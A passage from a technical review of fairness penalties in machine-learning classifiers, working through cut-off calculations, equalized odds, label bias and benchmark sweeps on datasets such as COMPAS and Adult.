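The odds that a patient with score x is ill are the group's base-rate odds multiplied by e^(2x − 2). The odds are even at x = 1 in group A and at x = 1 + ½ ln 4 = 1.69 in group B, where illness is rarer and the same score implies a lower chance of illness. Using these scores as cut-offs gives the highest possible accuracy, 86.5%, but misses 15.9% of ill patients in group A and 37.9% in group B, a gap of 22 percentage points.

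Adding λ × (FNR_B − FNR_A) to the error changes two of the four multipliers. The 0.25 on FNR_A becomes 0.25 − λ, and the 0.10 on FNR_B becomes 0.10 + λ. The best cut-offs are now

c_A = 1 − ½ ln((0.25 − λ) / 0.25)

c_B = 1 − ½ ln((0.10 + λ) / 0.40)

| λ | Cut-off, A | Cut-off, B | FNR, A | FNR, B | Gap | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 15.9% | 37.9% | 22 points | 0 |
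| 0.025 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 17.2% | 33.8% | 17 points | 0.07 points |
| 0.054 | 1.12 | 1.48 | 19.0% | 30.1% | 11 points | 0.28 points |
| 0.115 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 0 | 1.22 points |

Halving the gap lowers accuracy by about 0.3 points, and closing it lowers accuracy by about 1.2. Closing the first quarter of the gap has almost no effect on accuracy. The loss rises roughly with the square of the reduction in the gap because accuracy is flat near its maximum. The first patients whose decisions change are those near the cut-off, who are about as likely to be ill as healthy, so the new decision is wrong hardly more often than the old one. Menon and Williamson's general formula likewise adds up the distance between each person's probability and the cut-off for everyone whose decision changes. For ordinary accuracy, changing the decision about someone with probability p of being ill adds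 |2p − 1| expected errors.

Those distances are large by the time the gap closes. *Practical Estimation* gives the best equal-opportunity rule as a cut-off on the probability of illness. In this population, that cut-off is 1/(2 − λ/0.25) for group A and 1/(2 + λ/0.10) for group B. When the gap closes, the hospital flags patients in group A only if they are at least 65% likely to be ill, and patients in group B if they are at least 32% likely. These cut-offs illustrate the objection that Corbett-Davies and Goel raised to closing such gaps.

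The shared cut-off of 1.31 is also the best choice for a hospital that has the scores but does not know which group each patient belongs to. In this population, then, the 1.2 points are the accuracy gained by knowing group membership. This need not be true in other populations. It is true here because ill patients have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do healthy patients.

### Absolute and squared gaps

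The cut-offs in the table meet when (0.25 − λ)/0.25 equals (0.10 + λ)/0.40, which gives λ = 0.075/0.65, or about 0.115. Raising λ further has no effect, because training penalises the absolute gap and moving the cut-offs past this point would open a gap in the other direction. *Practical Estimation* proves a general limit for equal opportunity: λ never needs to exceed the larger of the two groups' positives, each measured as a share of the whole population, which is 0.25 here.

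A squared penalty, by contrast, weakens as the gap shrinks and so leaves some of it open. In this population the accuracy lost is close to 0.25(g₀ − g)², where g₀ is the original gap, g is the remaining gap, and both are fractions (0.22 for 22 points). Minimising 0.25(g₀ − g)² + λg² gives

g = g₀ / (1 + λ/0.25)

Setting λ = 0.25 halves the gap, λ = 1 leaves about 4.5 points and λ = 10 leaves a little over half a point. If the gap levels off just above zero as λ increases, the cause may be the squared penalty rather than a limit in the data.

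### When the penalty changes no decision

Some patients in this population lie arbitrarily close to the cut-off, so even a tiny λ changes some decisions. In the screening model, the only scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so nobody is close to the cut-off. Failing to flag a high scorer in group A adds 0.8 expected errors among 2,000 patients, which raises the overall error rate by 0.0004, and it raises the group's false negative rate by 0.9/500, or 0.0018. This is worthwhile only if λ is above 0.0004/0.0018, or about 0.22. Flagging a low scorer in group B adds as many errors but lowers that group's false negative rate by only 0.1/300, so it is worthwhile only if λ is above 1.2.

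So the penalty does nothing when λ is below 0.22. Just above that, the trained model stops flagging about 83 high scorers in group A, which closes the whole 15-point gap. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86.7%. The hospital misses about 75 more ill patients in group A and finds no more in group B. The frontier is a straight line, so a sweep of λ finds only its ends. Menon and Williamson describe a similar case, in which the features determine the label exactly and the frontier is straight wherever fairness reduces accuracy. When they replace the exact label with a probability that changes gradually, the frontier curves.

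Finocchiaro (2023), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, studies when adding a penalty to the loss leaves the best decisions unchanged. Under mild conditions, this holds for every possible population only if the penalty on its own would favour the same decisions as the loss, or would favour no decision over any other. Penalties on gaps in selection rates or error rates fail this test, while penalties on calibration error or on each group's average loss pass it. The penalties that pass can still help a model that is too simple to make the best decision about each person, but for a fully flexible model they only reward accuracy, as the loss already does.

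A penalty that fails the test will change decisions in some populations but not others. Suppose a lender penalises the selection gap between two applicants from different groups. If both are more than 50% likely to repay, the most accurate decision is to approve both. The gap is then already zero, so no λ changes the decision. If their chances are 70% and 40%, the most accurate decision is to approve only the first. Approving both raises expected error by 0.1 per applicant but closes the gap, so it becomes the better choice under the penalty once λ exceeds 0.1. Finocchiaro instead multiplies the loss by 1 − λ, with λ between 0 and 1, so the same switch happens at about 0.09.

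Finocchiaro then trained linear classifiers 30 times each on two datasets. In German lending records, 73% of applicants aged 25 or over and 58% of younger ones had the good outcome, so the typical member of either group should get the loan. Changing λ had little effect on any measure of fairness. In heart-disease records, the shares were 75% for one sex and 45% for the other. On this dataset, accuracy tended to fall once λ passed 0.3 (about 0.43 in the form used elsewhere in this section), and the selection gap narrowed. The false negative gap did not change significantly at any λ.

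Finocchiaro offers the typical member of each group as a partial explanation, which leaves out the spread of risk within the group. In the normal-score population, the typical member of group B is classified as healthy with or without the penalty, but the penalty still changes decisions about patients near the cut-off.

### Matching both error rates

Equalized odds is harder to meet than equal opportunity, as ROC curves show. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. A low cut-off flags almost everyone and gives a point near the top right, while a high one flags almost no one and gives a point near the bottom left. Random guessing gives the diagonal between those corners. We can reach any point on a group's curve by choosing a cut-off for that group, and any point between the curve and the diagonal by making some decisions at random.

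Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive and false positive rates, which means the same point on a ROC plot. In the normal-score population the two groups' ROC curves are identical, so a shared cut-off is enough. If the curves cross, cut-offs alone can put both groups at the crossing, though a different point that both can reach may be more accurate. If one curve lies wholly below the other, the group with the more informative scores has to be classified less accurately than its scores allow.

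*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two equal-sized groups, in each of which half the people are qualified. Qualified people in both groups have exam scores with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Unqualified people have a mean score of 0 in the privileged group but 1 in the unprivileged group, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified people less well in the unprivileged group. The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the privileged group, with 2.3% error, and 2.5 for the unprivileged group, with 6.7% error.

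To satisfy equal opportunity, the developer can raise the privileged group's cut-off to 2.5. The group's false negative rate rises to 6.7%, but its false positive rate falls to 0.6%, so average error across the groups rises only from 4.5% to 5.2%. Equalized odds also requires the group to have a 6.7% false positive rate, and no cut-off produces both rates. The developer could instead keep the group's cut-off at 2 and decide about 9% of its cases by coin toss, which would raise average error to 6.7%.

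Where cut-offs can be adjusted, matching error rates by randomly changing decisions loses more accuracy than necessary. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) prove in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* that, if the ROC curves are concave, randomly flipping decisions is strictly less accurate at exact equalized odds than their method, which retrains a network's last layer with a separate constant for each group. On the COMPAS data, their unpenalised network was 65.6% accurate, and its false positive and true positive gaps summed to 38.9 points. Hardt and colleagues' flipping method lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and left a gap of 9.9 points. Group-specific thresholds lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and left a gap of 2.2, while retraining lowered it by 1.7 and left 1.0. These are averages of three runs whose accuracy varied by half a point or more, so the difference in accuracy between thresholds and retraining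 is within the noise.

Chai and colleagues also calculate the highest accuracy that any method should be able to reach while keeping the gaps between groups below a set size. They treat each group's true positive rate and true negative rate (the share of actual negatives that the model labels negative) as numbers they can choose freely, provided that overall accuracy does not exceed the ordinary model's and accuracy within each group does not exceed the best that ordinary training achieves for it. On COMPAS, census records and celebrity photographs, the highest accuracy barely falls as the allowed gap shrinks. They take this as a sign that equalized odds and accuracy need not conflict.

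The calculation does not support that conclusion, because it leaves out the ROC curves. In the normal-score population, the ceilings on accuracy are 84.1% for group A and 88.8% for group B. A true positive rate of 76.4% and a false positive rate of 8.1% in both groups would meet both ceilings exactly, so the calculation would show no loss of accuracy from equalized odds. But at a false positive rate of 8.1% the test identifies only 72.6% of ill patients, and the actual loss is 1.2 points of accuracy. The limit is a valid ceiling, but the fact that it is flat does not show that a model can reach it.

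A second formula from Chai and colleagues does allow for the overlap between positives and negatives. It assumes that the network's raw outputs are normally distributed with the same spread in every subgroup. For exact equalized odds, it predicts accuracy losses of 1.3 points on COMPAS, 2.9 on the photographs and 4.4 on the census data. Retraining lowered accuracy by 1.7, 1.1 and 1.7 points. It left a gap of about three points on the photographs and the census data, which may explain some of the difference between the predicted and measured losses there.

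### Criteria that exclude each other

A model that meets equalized odds usually fails other fairness criteria. Chai and colleagues give a short proof for demographic parity. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f. A group with base rate b then receives positive predictions at the rate bt + (1 − b)f. For this to be equal in groups with base rates b_A and b_B,

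(b_A − b_B)(t − f) = 0

If the base rates differ, t must equal f. The model then flags ill and healthy patients at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about illness, and it can't be more accurate than one that makes the same prediction for everyone. In the normal-score population, 35% of patients are ill, so the most accurate model that meets both criteria flags nobody and is right 65% of the time.

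Each criterion alone reduces accuracy much less. Equalized odds allows 85.2% accuracy in this population. Demographic parity allows 80.3%, with cut-offs of 1.77 for group A and 0.92 for group B. It also reverses the original gap, so the model would miss 41% of ill patients in group A and 14% in group B. A developer who reports "the cost of fairness" without naming the criterion could mean a loss of 1.2 or 6.2 percentage points.

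Calibration conflicts with equal error rates for a similar reason. Among the patients a model flags, the share who are ill is bt / (bt + (1 − b)f), which rises with the base rate b unless f is zero. When the model closes the gap in the normal-score population, 89% of flagged patients in group A are ill, compared with 66% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016 and Chouldechova in 2017 established conflicts of this kind. Chai and colleagues also cite later work showing that a model can come close to meeting several criteria at once.

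### When the cost can vanish

All these losses in accuracy depend on the data describing the world correctly. Several researchers argue that closing a gap appears to reduce accuracy because the developer measures accuracy against biased data.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the bias to the features. They assume a "construct space" of true abilities, where the best classifier already satisfies equal opportunity, and treat the features in the data as a noisier record of ability for one group. They measure how well each group's features separate positives from negatives with Chernoff information, which approximates how fast the lowest possible error shrinks. In the exam example, it is 2 for the privileged group and 1.125 for the unprivileged group. If the two values are equal, the most accurate classifiers also satisfy equal opportunity, as measured using the same approximation. If they differ,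 equal opportunity makes the classifier worse for at least one group.

Dutta and colleagues' main theorem concerns the rule that keeps the privileged group's cut-off and moves the unprivileged group's until the two false negative rates match. In the exam example, this lowers the unprivileged group's cut-off from 2.5 to 2 and raises that group's error from 6.7% to 9.1%. They prove that there is always an "ideal" distribution for the unprivileged group on which the same rule is the most accurate and also satisfies equal opportunity. In the example, the ideal distribution gives unqualified members of the unprivileged group a mean score of 0 instead of 1, which makes 2 the best cut-off, with 2.3% error.

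The theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists, but not that it is the true one. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more than one and suggest choosing the one closest to the data. Because one always exists, finding it is not evidence that the data are biased. The proof also assumes unlimited data, correct labels and, in its main form, a base rate of one half in both groups. In the normal-score population, that last assumption would remove the trade-off, because both groups have equally informative scores and the whole cost comes from different base rates. Chai and colleagues object more broadly that the assumptions are too strong for real data.

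These objections don't affect the paper's practical result. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature improves separation exactly when it contains information about the label that the existing features lack. Their example adds a second score for the unprivileged group, with a mean of 1 for unqualified people and 2 for qualified ones. This cuts the group's lowest error from 6.7% to 5.7%, and its error when its false negative rate matches the privileged group's from 9.1% to 7.3%. Like following Chen and colleagues' advice to look at the data first, adding such a feature reduces the accuracy lost on the data the developer actually has.

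Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, model data in which some of one group's positives are mislabelled as negatives or missing. They prove that choosing the most accurate classifier on the biased data, subject to equal opportunity, can yield the most accurate classifier on the true data. Equalized odds and demographic parity do not achieve this under such broad conditions.

Equal opportunity has an advantage here because it compares only false negative rates, which stay accurate when positives are mislabelled as negatives at random. The positives still labelled correctly are a random sample of all true positives, so their scores have the same distribution. The recorded negatives, however, include the mislabelled positives, which distort the false positive rate.

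The effect appears in a variation on the normal-score population where half of each group is truly ill, but the records list a random 30% of group B's ill patients as healthy.

| Model | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the records | 79.8% | 82.9% | 13.5 points |
| Most accurate on the records with no gap | 79.3% | 83.8% | 0 |

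Closing the gap appears to lower accuracy by half a point but actually raises it by almost a full point. Accuracy still falls short of the best possible on the true labels, 84.1%, because the false negatives in the records raise the shared cut-off from 1.00 to 1.18. The cut-off would rise less if group A were larger. Blum and Stangl obtain full recovery by assuming that group A is large, that the labels are not too noisy, and that the label noise is independent and identically distributed. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, calls their distribution stylised and extends the result to any population and any type of classifier, provided that the most accurate classifier on the true data is robust and already fair, and that the bias meets certain conditions.

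In most cases, whether closing the gap lowers accuracy depends on whether the most accurate classifier is already fair. If the base rates of 50% and 20% in the original population are real, the most accurate classifier has a 22-point gap, so it is not fair. If the 20% comes from undiagnosed illness in group B, some or all of the apparent loss of accuracy is not real. You usually can't tell which is true from the recorded labels alone, and errors in real records may not be random either. For instance, a hospital might miss mild cases more often than severe ones, and the recorded positives would then no longer be a representative sample of the people who are ill.

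Experiments in which researchers have unbiased data for comparison support the argument. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick and colleagues (2019) call the trade-off between accuracy and fairness a false notion. They injected label bias and selection bias of increasing strength into a dataset and tested six models on both biased and unbiased data, according to *How to be fair?* (2024). That paper re-examines the experiment and stresses that the two biases should produce different results. For example, reweighting the training examples corrected selection bias but not label bias.

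*ABCFair* (2024) trained several fairness methods on the biased labels of a school-performance dataset that also has unbiased labels, using five random splits of the data. As fairness increased, accuracy fell when measured against the biased labels but rose when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is one dataset, but the reversal suggests that ranking methods by a single set of labels can mislead. A developer who suspects label bias would learn more from a small sample of carefully checked labels than from another sweep of λ.

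### Estimating the frontier from limited data

The theory so far assumes that the developer knows the population. *Practical Estimation* shows how to approximate the frontier from a sample, using only each person's group and probability of being positive. The method uses one part of the sample to estimate the base rates, which determine the cut-offs for a given λ, and the other part to estimate the error and gap that those cut-offs produce. Because λ has a known maximum, it can search for the value that gives a chosen gap by repeatedly halving the range.

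The estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, but more slowly when positives are rare. Other things being equal, halving the share of the population that is both positive and in group B nearly triples the bound on the error in that group's cut-off. On census data, with probabilities from an ordinary logistic regression, the estimated frontier still had lower error than every fair classifier in the comparison. If those probabilities are wrong for one group, the estimated frontier will be wrong too.

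Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study what happens when a developer with limited training data aims for a point on the frontier. They use linear regression and measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' average squared errors. Their parameter λ weights one group's error, not the gap between groups, so raising it past the point where the errors are equal makes the gap grow again.

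They find that when data are limited, one group's error can rise while the other's falls, even if the weighted total error rises only slightly. The developer then gets a different balance from the intended one. The distance between the achieved and intended errors shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, for all values of λ at once, so a larger sample from one group does not compensate for a smaller sample from the other.

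Their advice on collecting data depends on how much the groups differ. If the features predict the outcome in much the same way in both groups, a developer should collect more data on the group with more weight in the objective and more varied features. If the relationships differ a lot and the developer does not already know how the features are distributed in each group, the sample sizes should be closer to equal. A calculation for logistic regression gives the same pattern of uneven errors, so the problem is not confined to linear models.

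## Benchmark experiments that sweep the weight

Theory gives the best trade-off when the population's distribution is known. On real records, researchers estimate it by sweeping λ, and most use the same few public datasets, especially COMPAS and Adult, a set of 1994 US census records.

### How the price differs between datasets

Berk and colleagues ran an early sweep of this kind in 2017 on six datasets. They used logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes and linear regression for quantities such as a crime rate, and they tried three penalties. The strict individual penalty compares people pair by pair. The group penalty averages the pairs' differences before squaring, so overrating some members of a group can make up for underrating others. The hybrid penalty averages separately among positives and among negatives, so it closely resembles Bechavod and Ligett's average-score penalty on both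 error rates.

"A Convex Framework for Fair Regression" compares datasets using a "price of fairness". The price is calculated relative to a model trained without the penalty. For a chosen fraction of that model's penalty, it is the lowest squared error any model can reach without exceeding that fraction, divided by the unpenalised model's squared error. A price of 1.1 at one half therefore means that halving the penalty raises squared error by 10%. Squared error measures how far the predicted values lie from the outcomes. It can rise without any decision changing, so a given price does not correspond to a fixed loss of accuracy.

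| Dataset | Outcome | Records | Cost of reducing the individual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Earns over $50,000 | 32,561 | Roughly constant rate |
| Law School | Passes the bar exam | 27,478 | Roughly constant rate |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | 1,994 | Roughly constant rate |
| Sentencing | Length of sentence | 5,969 | Roughly constant rate |
| Default | Defaults on a credit card | 30,000 | Almost free, then steep |
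| COMPAS | Violent reoffending within two years | 3,373 | Almost free, then steep |

As λ increased, overall squared error rose only mildly on COMPAS and Sentencing, but steadily on Law School and on Communities and Crime. One reason may be that some models have little accuracy to lose. Every model ends up at a constant prediction when λ is large enough, and if the features explain a share R² of the variation in the outcome, the best constant prediction has 1/(1 − R²) times the squared error of the unpenalised model. The error can therefore reach at most 1.11 times its unpenalised level for a model that explains 10% of the variation, and twice that level for one that explains half. A small increase may mean that the predictions were poor to begin with.

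Berk and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group, which in theory can only improve the trade-off. In practice it barely helped and sometimes hurt, because each model learned from fewer people and overfitted more. On the Law School data, however, a single model lost much more accuracy than separate models under the group penalty. They mainly concluded that the trade-off depends heavily on the dataset and the penalty, and they found few general rules.

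### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Later sweeps were much larger. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Fair Fairness Benchmark because published results were hard to compare. The accuracies that earlier papers reported for Adult differed by up to 17 percentage points, many times the accuracy lost to a moderate penalty. Han, Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how researchers prepared and split the data.

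*FFB: A Fair Fairness Benchmark for In-Processing Group Fairness Methods* compares ordinary training with seven fairness methods on 14 datasets, all prepared the same way. Ten of the datasets are tables and four are classification tasks on face photographs. The seven methods are average-score penalties for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, a mutual-information penalty, HSIC, and two adversarial methods. For the tables, every model was a neural network with two layers of 256 units. The 45,079 training runs took 14,428 hours on graphics processors.

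Each method had its own range of weights. The weights on the average-score penalties ran from 0.2 to 4 in 14 steps, and those on HSIC ran from 50 to 1,000 in 15. In most cases a larger weight produced a smaller gap, and Han and colleagues conclude that developers can generally control the trade-off through the weight. HSIC gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness on tabular data, but did less well on photographs.

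The main exception was adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network, the adversary, to guess each person's group from the classifier's predictions. The objective rewards the classifier when the adversary fails, and λ sets the size of the reward. When Han and colleagues plotted the results for many values of λ, the points were scattered with no consistent trade-off.

They do not explain why. One likely reason is that the penalty depends on how good the adversary is at that moment. If the adversary has fallen behind, it guesses group membership badly even when the predictions reveal a lot about it, so the penalty is small and its gradient may point the wrong way. A larger λ then amplifies an unreliable signal. The proof that a larger weight can't increase the penalty also assumes that the penalty is a fixed function of the model, which would hold here only if the adversary were optimal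 after every step.

Adversarial training can work better than this. LAFTR, the other adversarial method, removes group information from an intermediate representation of the data, and it had the benchmark's steadiest fairness results. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, could also control the effect of an adversarial penalty by changing its weight. They attached the adversary to a network trained on a very large number of synthetic tables, and averaged the results over 120 prediction tasks. The varied training data and the averaging would both tend to smooth out erratic behaviour on any one task.

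The benchmark's sweeps are good evidence that adjusting a penalty's weight can control the measure it targets, but much weaker evidence about the accuracy cost of equal error rates. Han and colleagues plot accuracy against the selection gap and against a related measure that compares the groups' whole score distributions, and neither measure uses the true labels. Their main trade-off plots also leave out the two penalties designed for error rates. When base rates differ, closing a selection gap can open an error-rate gap in the other direction, as it did in the normal-score population.

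Changing the weight had no effect on the selection gap in one dataset, the Jigsaw collection of online comments. The benchmark uses this dataset in an extra experiment where the model predicts whether a comment is toxic. The weight did affect the ratio between the groups' selection rates.

### Why gaps are noisier than accuracy

On tables and photographs, fairness measures varied much more between training runs than accuracy did. On the comments, Han and colleagues report the opposite, but their caption for the same curves describes fairness as the more variable, and the unpenalised models agree with the caption. Over ten runs, accuracy on the comments was 68.1 ± 0.7% and the equalized-odds gap between genders was 13.4 ± 6.5 points. (The figure after ± is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average.)

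The results are noisy partly because error rates are averages over small subsets of people. The table below gives results for the benchmark's unpenalised models, each run ten times with different random splits of the data.

| Dataset and groups | Records | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, gender | 1,000 | 75.4 ± 2.0% | 14.5 ± 11.6 points |
| German credit, age | 1,000 | 75.2 ± 2.2% | 18.0 ± 10.7 points |
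| COMPAS, race | 6,172 | 67.1 ± 1.1% | 29.0 ± 6.7 points |
| Bank marketing, age | 41,188 | 91.2 ± 0.6% | 10.7 ± 5.7 points |
| Adult, gender | 45,222 | 85.4 ± 0.3% | 14.2 ± 3.1 points |
| KDD census, gender | 292,550 | 94.9 ± 0.5% | 15.0 ± 7.1 points |
| ACS income, race | 195,665 | 82.4 ± 0.1% | 9.7 ± 0.7 points |

The German credit dataset covers 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 30% are bad risks and 31% are women. A test set of 300 would contain about 28 women and 62 men who are bad risks. If the model wrongly approves about half of the bad risks, chance alone would typically move the gap in false positive rates between women and men by 11 points. Because researchers report the gap without its sign, these errors do not cancel out, and a model with no real gap would still show an average gap of about nine points.

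This makes sweeps on German credit hard to interpret. If a penalty halved the gender gap from 14.5 points to about 7, with ten runs at each weight and the same spread, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about five points. The improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance, and a penalty that did nothing could easily appear to work.

Training is the second source, and more data do not necessarily remove it. In the KDD census data, the gap varied by seven points between runs despite nearly 300,000 records. The models ranked people almost identically each time, with an AUC (the chance that a model scores a random positive above a random negative) of 94.03 ± 0.04%. The scores must therefore have shifted up or down relative to the cut-off between runs.

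A small shift of this kind changes error rates but hardly affects accuracy, which is flat near its maximum. In the normal-score population, moving group B's cut-off from 1.69 to 1.58 changes that group's false negative rate by four points and overall accuracy by about 0.05. Han and colleagues found that fairness measures stabilised when they reduced the size of the training steps on a schedule and stopped once the steps were very small.

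They consider four of the ten tabular datasets suitable for studying fairness: Adult, COMPAS, and two tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS), which predict income and travel time. On the other six, the unpenalised model's gap was too small or too variable. Many older papers report results on German credit or Bank marketing, where a small difference between methods means little.

### Faults in the COMPAS data

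COMPAS passes that test because its gaps are large, but there is no single COMPAS dataset. Berk and colleagues used 3,373 records; Bechavod and Ligett, 5,278; Han and colleagues, 6,172; Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, about 7,220; and Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, 11,750. Some of the differences come from filtering. The outcome also varies, since Berk and colleagues predicted violent reoffending, while the others mostly predicted any reoffending.

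The best-known fault in the COMPAS data, which Matias Barenstein identified in 2019, is that ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, so the data contain too many reoffenders. The two-year reoffending rate is 45% in the file and about 36% after correction. Barenstein found that the error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates of the COMPAS score itself, because each is calculated only among people with the same true label. The error does change the base rate, which affects calibration, the most accurate cut-off and the accuracy of a constant prediction. The benchmark's version still has 45% positives.

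The labels also record arrests. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour, the labels are biased, and a penalty equalises errors in predicting arrests, which may differ from errors in predicting crime. In *ABCFair*, accuracy fell on biased labels but rose on unbiased ones, so label bias could affect whether a penalty appears to reduce accuracy. COMPAS has no unbiased labels to check against.

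*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) swept the weight λ on four datasets. Its unpenalised model was 96.6% accurate on COMPAS, where other studies get between 65% and 69%. Accuracy that high suggests that the features included information recorded after the prediction date, which may have revealed the outcome, so the framework's COMPAS curve is probably a poor guide to the real trade-off. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting fairness methods, cites work in which Fabris and colleagues judge Adult, COMPAS and German credit all unsuitable for comparing such methods.

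### Error-rate gaps in recent sweeps

Studies from 2026 measure error rates more directly, though not all of them penalise those rates. Lin and Booth address the case where a developer doesn't know people's groups. Their method estimates each person's group from related features, such as age and marital status. It then subtracts from every feature the part that the estimated group predicts, and trains a logistic regression on what remains, with a penalty on the association between predictions and estimated group.

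The table gives averages over five random splits. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 68.1 ± 0.4% | 24.2 ± 2.1 points |
| COMPAS | Constraint using the true group | 67.4 ± 0.2% | 15.4 ± 3.2 points |
| COMPAS | Lin and Booth, λ = 0.3 | 67.8 ± 1.0% | 13.0 ± 1.7 points |
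| Adult | Ordinary | 85.6 ± 0.1% | 4.6 ± 0.6 points |
| Adult | Constraint using the true group | 84.5 ± 0.2% | 4.0 ± 0.4 points |
| Adult | Lin and Booth, λ = 0.3 | 83.7 ± 3.9% | 2.5 ± 0.7 points |

The gap in error rates between groups shrank by 46% on both COMPAS and Adult. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points on COMPAS, which is well within the noise, and by an average of 1.9 points on Adult. The standard deviation on Adult also grew from 0.1 to 3.9 points, so accuracy must have dropped sharply on at least one split.

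These results do not isolate the effect of the weight. Even at λ = 0, the method would differ from the ordinary model because it would still use the altered features, and some of the reduction may come from that step. The group estimates are also weak, with an AUC of 0.62 on COMPAS, where 0.5 is guessing. The penalty targets differences in predictions, whatever the true label. It probably narrowed the error-rate gap on COMPAS because the ordinary model scores black defendants higher among both reoffenders and non-reoffenders, so bringing the groups' scores together reduces the gap in both.

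Kenfack and colleagues tested a different kind of model, the tabular foundation model, on many more tasks. Its developer trains it once on a large collection of tables, and it then makes predictions for a new table from a set of labelled examples, with no further training. The team trained versions with λ set to 0.1, 0.7, 10 and 25, and tested them on 120 tasks built from US census surveys, one for each combination of five outcomes, three group attributes and eight states.

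At λ = 0.7, the gaps were 32–36% smaller than those of the strongest ordinary foundation model, and accuracy was 5.3% lower in relative terms. At λ = 25, the gaps were 51–75% smaller. Across the weights, accuracy fell by between 2% and 11%. That is a larger loss than in Lin and Booth's COMPAS result, but it probably overstates the effect of the penalty. Kenfack and colleagues compared a lightweight network with stronger models from other developers, which would be more accurate even at λ = 0. The developer of the foundation model also chooses the weight, since a bank that uses the model can't change λ without training a new one.

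### The usual shape of the curve

On most of these curves, the first reductions in the gap lower accuracy only slightly. In *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026), raising λ from 0 to 2 on Adult cut the selection gap by 41%, while accuracy fell by 1.2 points for logistic regression and 0.9 for a support vector machine. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* found that accuracy on Adult started at 84.9%, stayed roughly stable at small weights and dropped visibly at larger ones. Lin and Booth's result on COMPAS, where removing nearly half the gap lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, fits the same pattern. This is expected in theory because borderline decisions change first.

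Closing the rest of the gap lowers accuracy further. On COMPAS, Bechavod and Ligett's penalty closed both gaps almost completely and lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, about six times the loss Lin and Booth found when closing half the gap. The two studies used different records and methods, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Accuracy falls much further if a penalty is so strict that only a constant prediction satisfies it. Given the shares of positives in the Fair Fairness Benchmark, a constant prediction is right for 75% of people in Adult and 55% in COMPAS. The benchmark's unpenalised models reach 85% and 67%, so such a penalty can lower accuracy by at most about 10 points on Adult and 12 on COMPAS.

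The steepness of the curve also depends on whether the most useful features reveal group membership. Lin and Booth simulated this with three yes-or-no features, two of which differed in frequency between the groups. When the strongest predictor was one of those two, the error rate ranged from about 10% to 30% as λ rose from 0 to 3. When the strongest predictor was the third feature, the error rate stayed between 18% and 25%. The penalty removes the most predictive information in the first case but can leave it in place in the second.

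At very large weights, curves tend to go flat or become erratic. They go flat when the penalty has nothing left to reduce, either because the gap has closed or because the model has become constant, as Berk and colleagues' models did. They become erratic when the prediction loss has too little influence to keep the model stable. In the same simulation, both the error rate and the difference between groups varied more from run to run as λ increased. The large spread in accuracy on Adult at λ = 0.3 may be an early sign of the same problem, which would mean that it can begin at small weights.

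Not every curve has this shape. Under the individual penalty, four of Berk and colleagues' six datasets had no initial stretch where unfairness fell with little loss of accuracy. On the toxic comments, changing the weight didn't move the selection gap at all. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), no value of λ brought the disparity, averaged over five training runs, below the unpenalised model's. A developer who tried a single weight there could not tell whether the weight was wrong or the method did not work. Some sweeps also stop too early to show the whole curve. On Adult, 59% of the selection gap remained at λ = 2, the largest weight that *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* tried, so the steep part of the curve may lie beyond it.

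### "Fairness for free"

A small penalty sometimes leaves accuracy unchanged or even raises it. Islam and colleagues call this "fairness for free" and give two reasons. First, a penalty restricts the model, which can reduce overfitting, as other forms of regularisation do. Second, many different models can make the same number of errors but distribute them differently between groups, so a penalty can pick out a fairer one without reducing accuracy.

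They tested the idea on four datasets with two methods, an adversarial one and a penalty on the ratios between subgroups' selection rates. They first trained 96 ordinary networks with different settings, such as layer size and learning rate, and kept the most accurate. They then added fairness to a network with the same settings, trying ten values of the weight λ. Separately, they tried ten values of λ with each of the 96 combinations of settings, 960 models in all, and chose the fairest one that was at least as accurate as the ordinary network on validation data.

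The results below are for the adversarial method on separate test data. HHP contains health records for 171,070 patients, and the task is to predict a measure of mortality risk.

| Dataset and groups | Ordinary: accuracy, selection gap | λ only: accuracy, selection gap | All settings: accuracy, selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68.8%, 14.5 points | 68.8%, 4.5 points | 69.4%, 2.6 points |
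| Adult, gender | 85.4%, 18.4 points | 85.2%, 12.0 points | 85.6%, 14.9 points |
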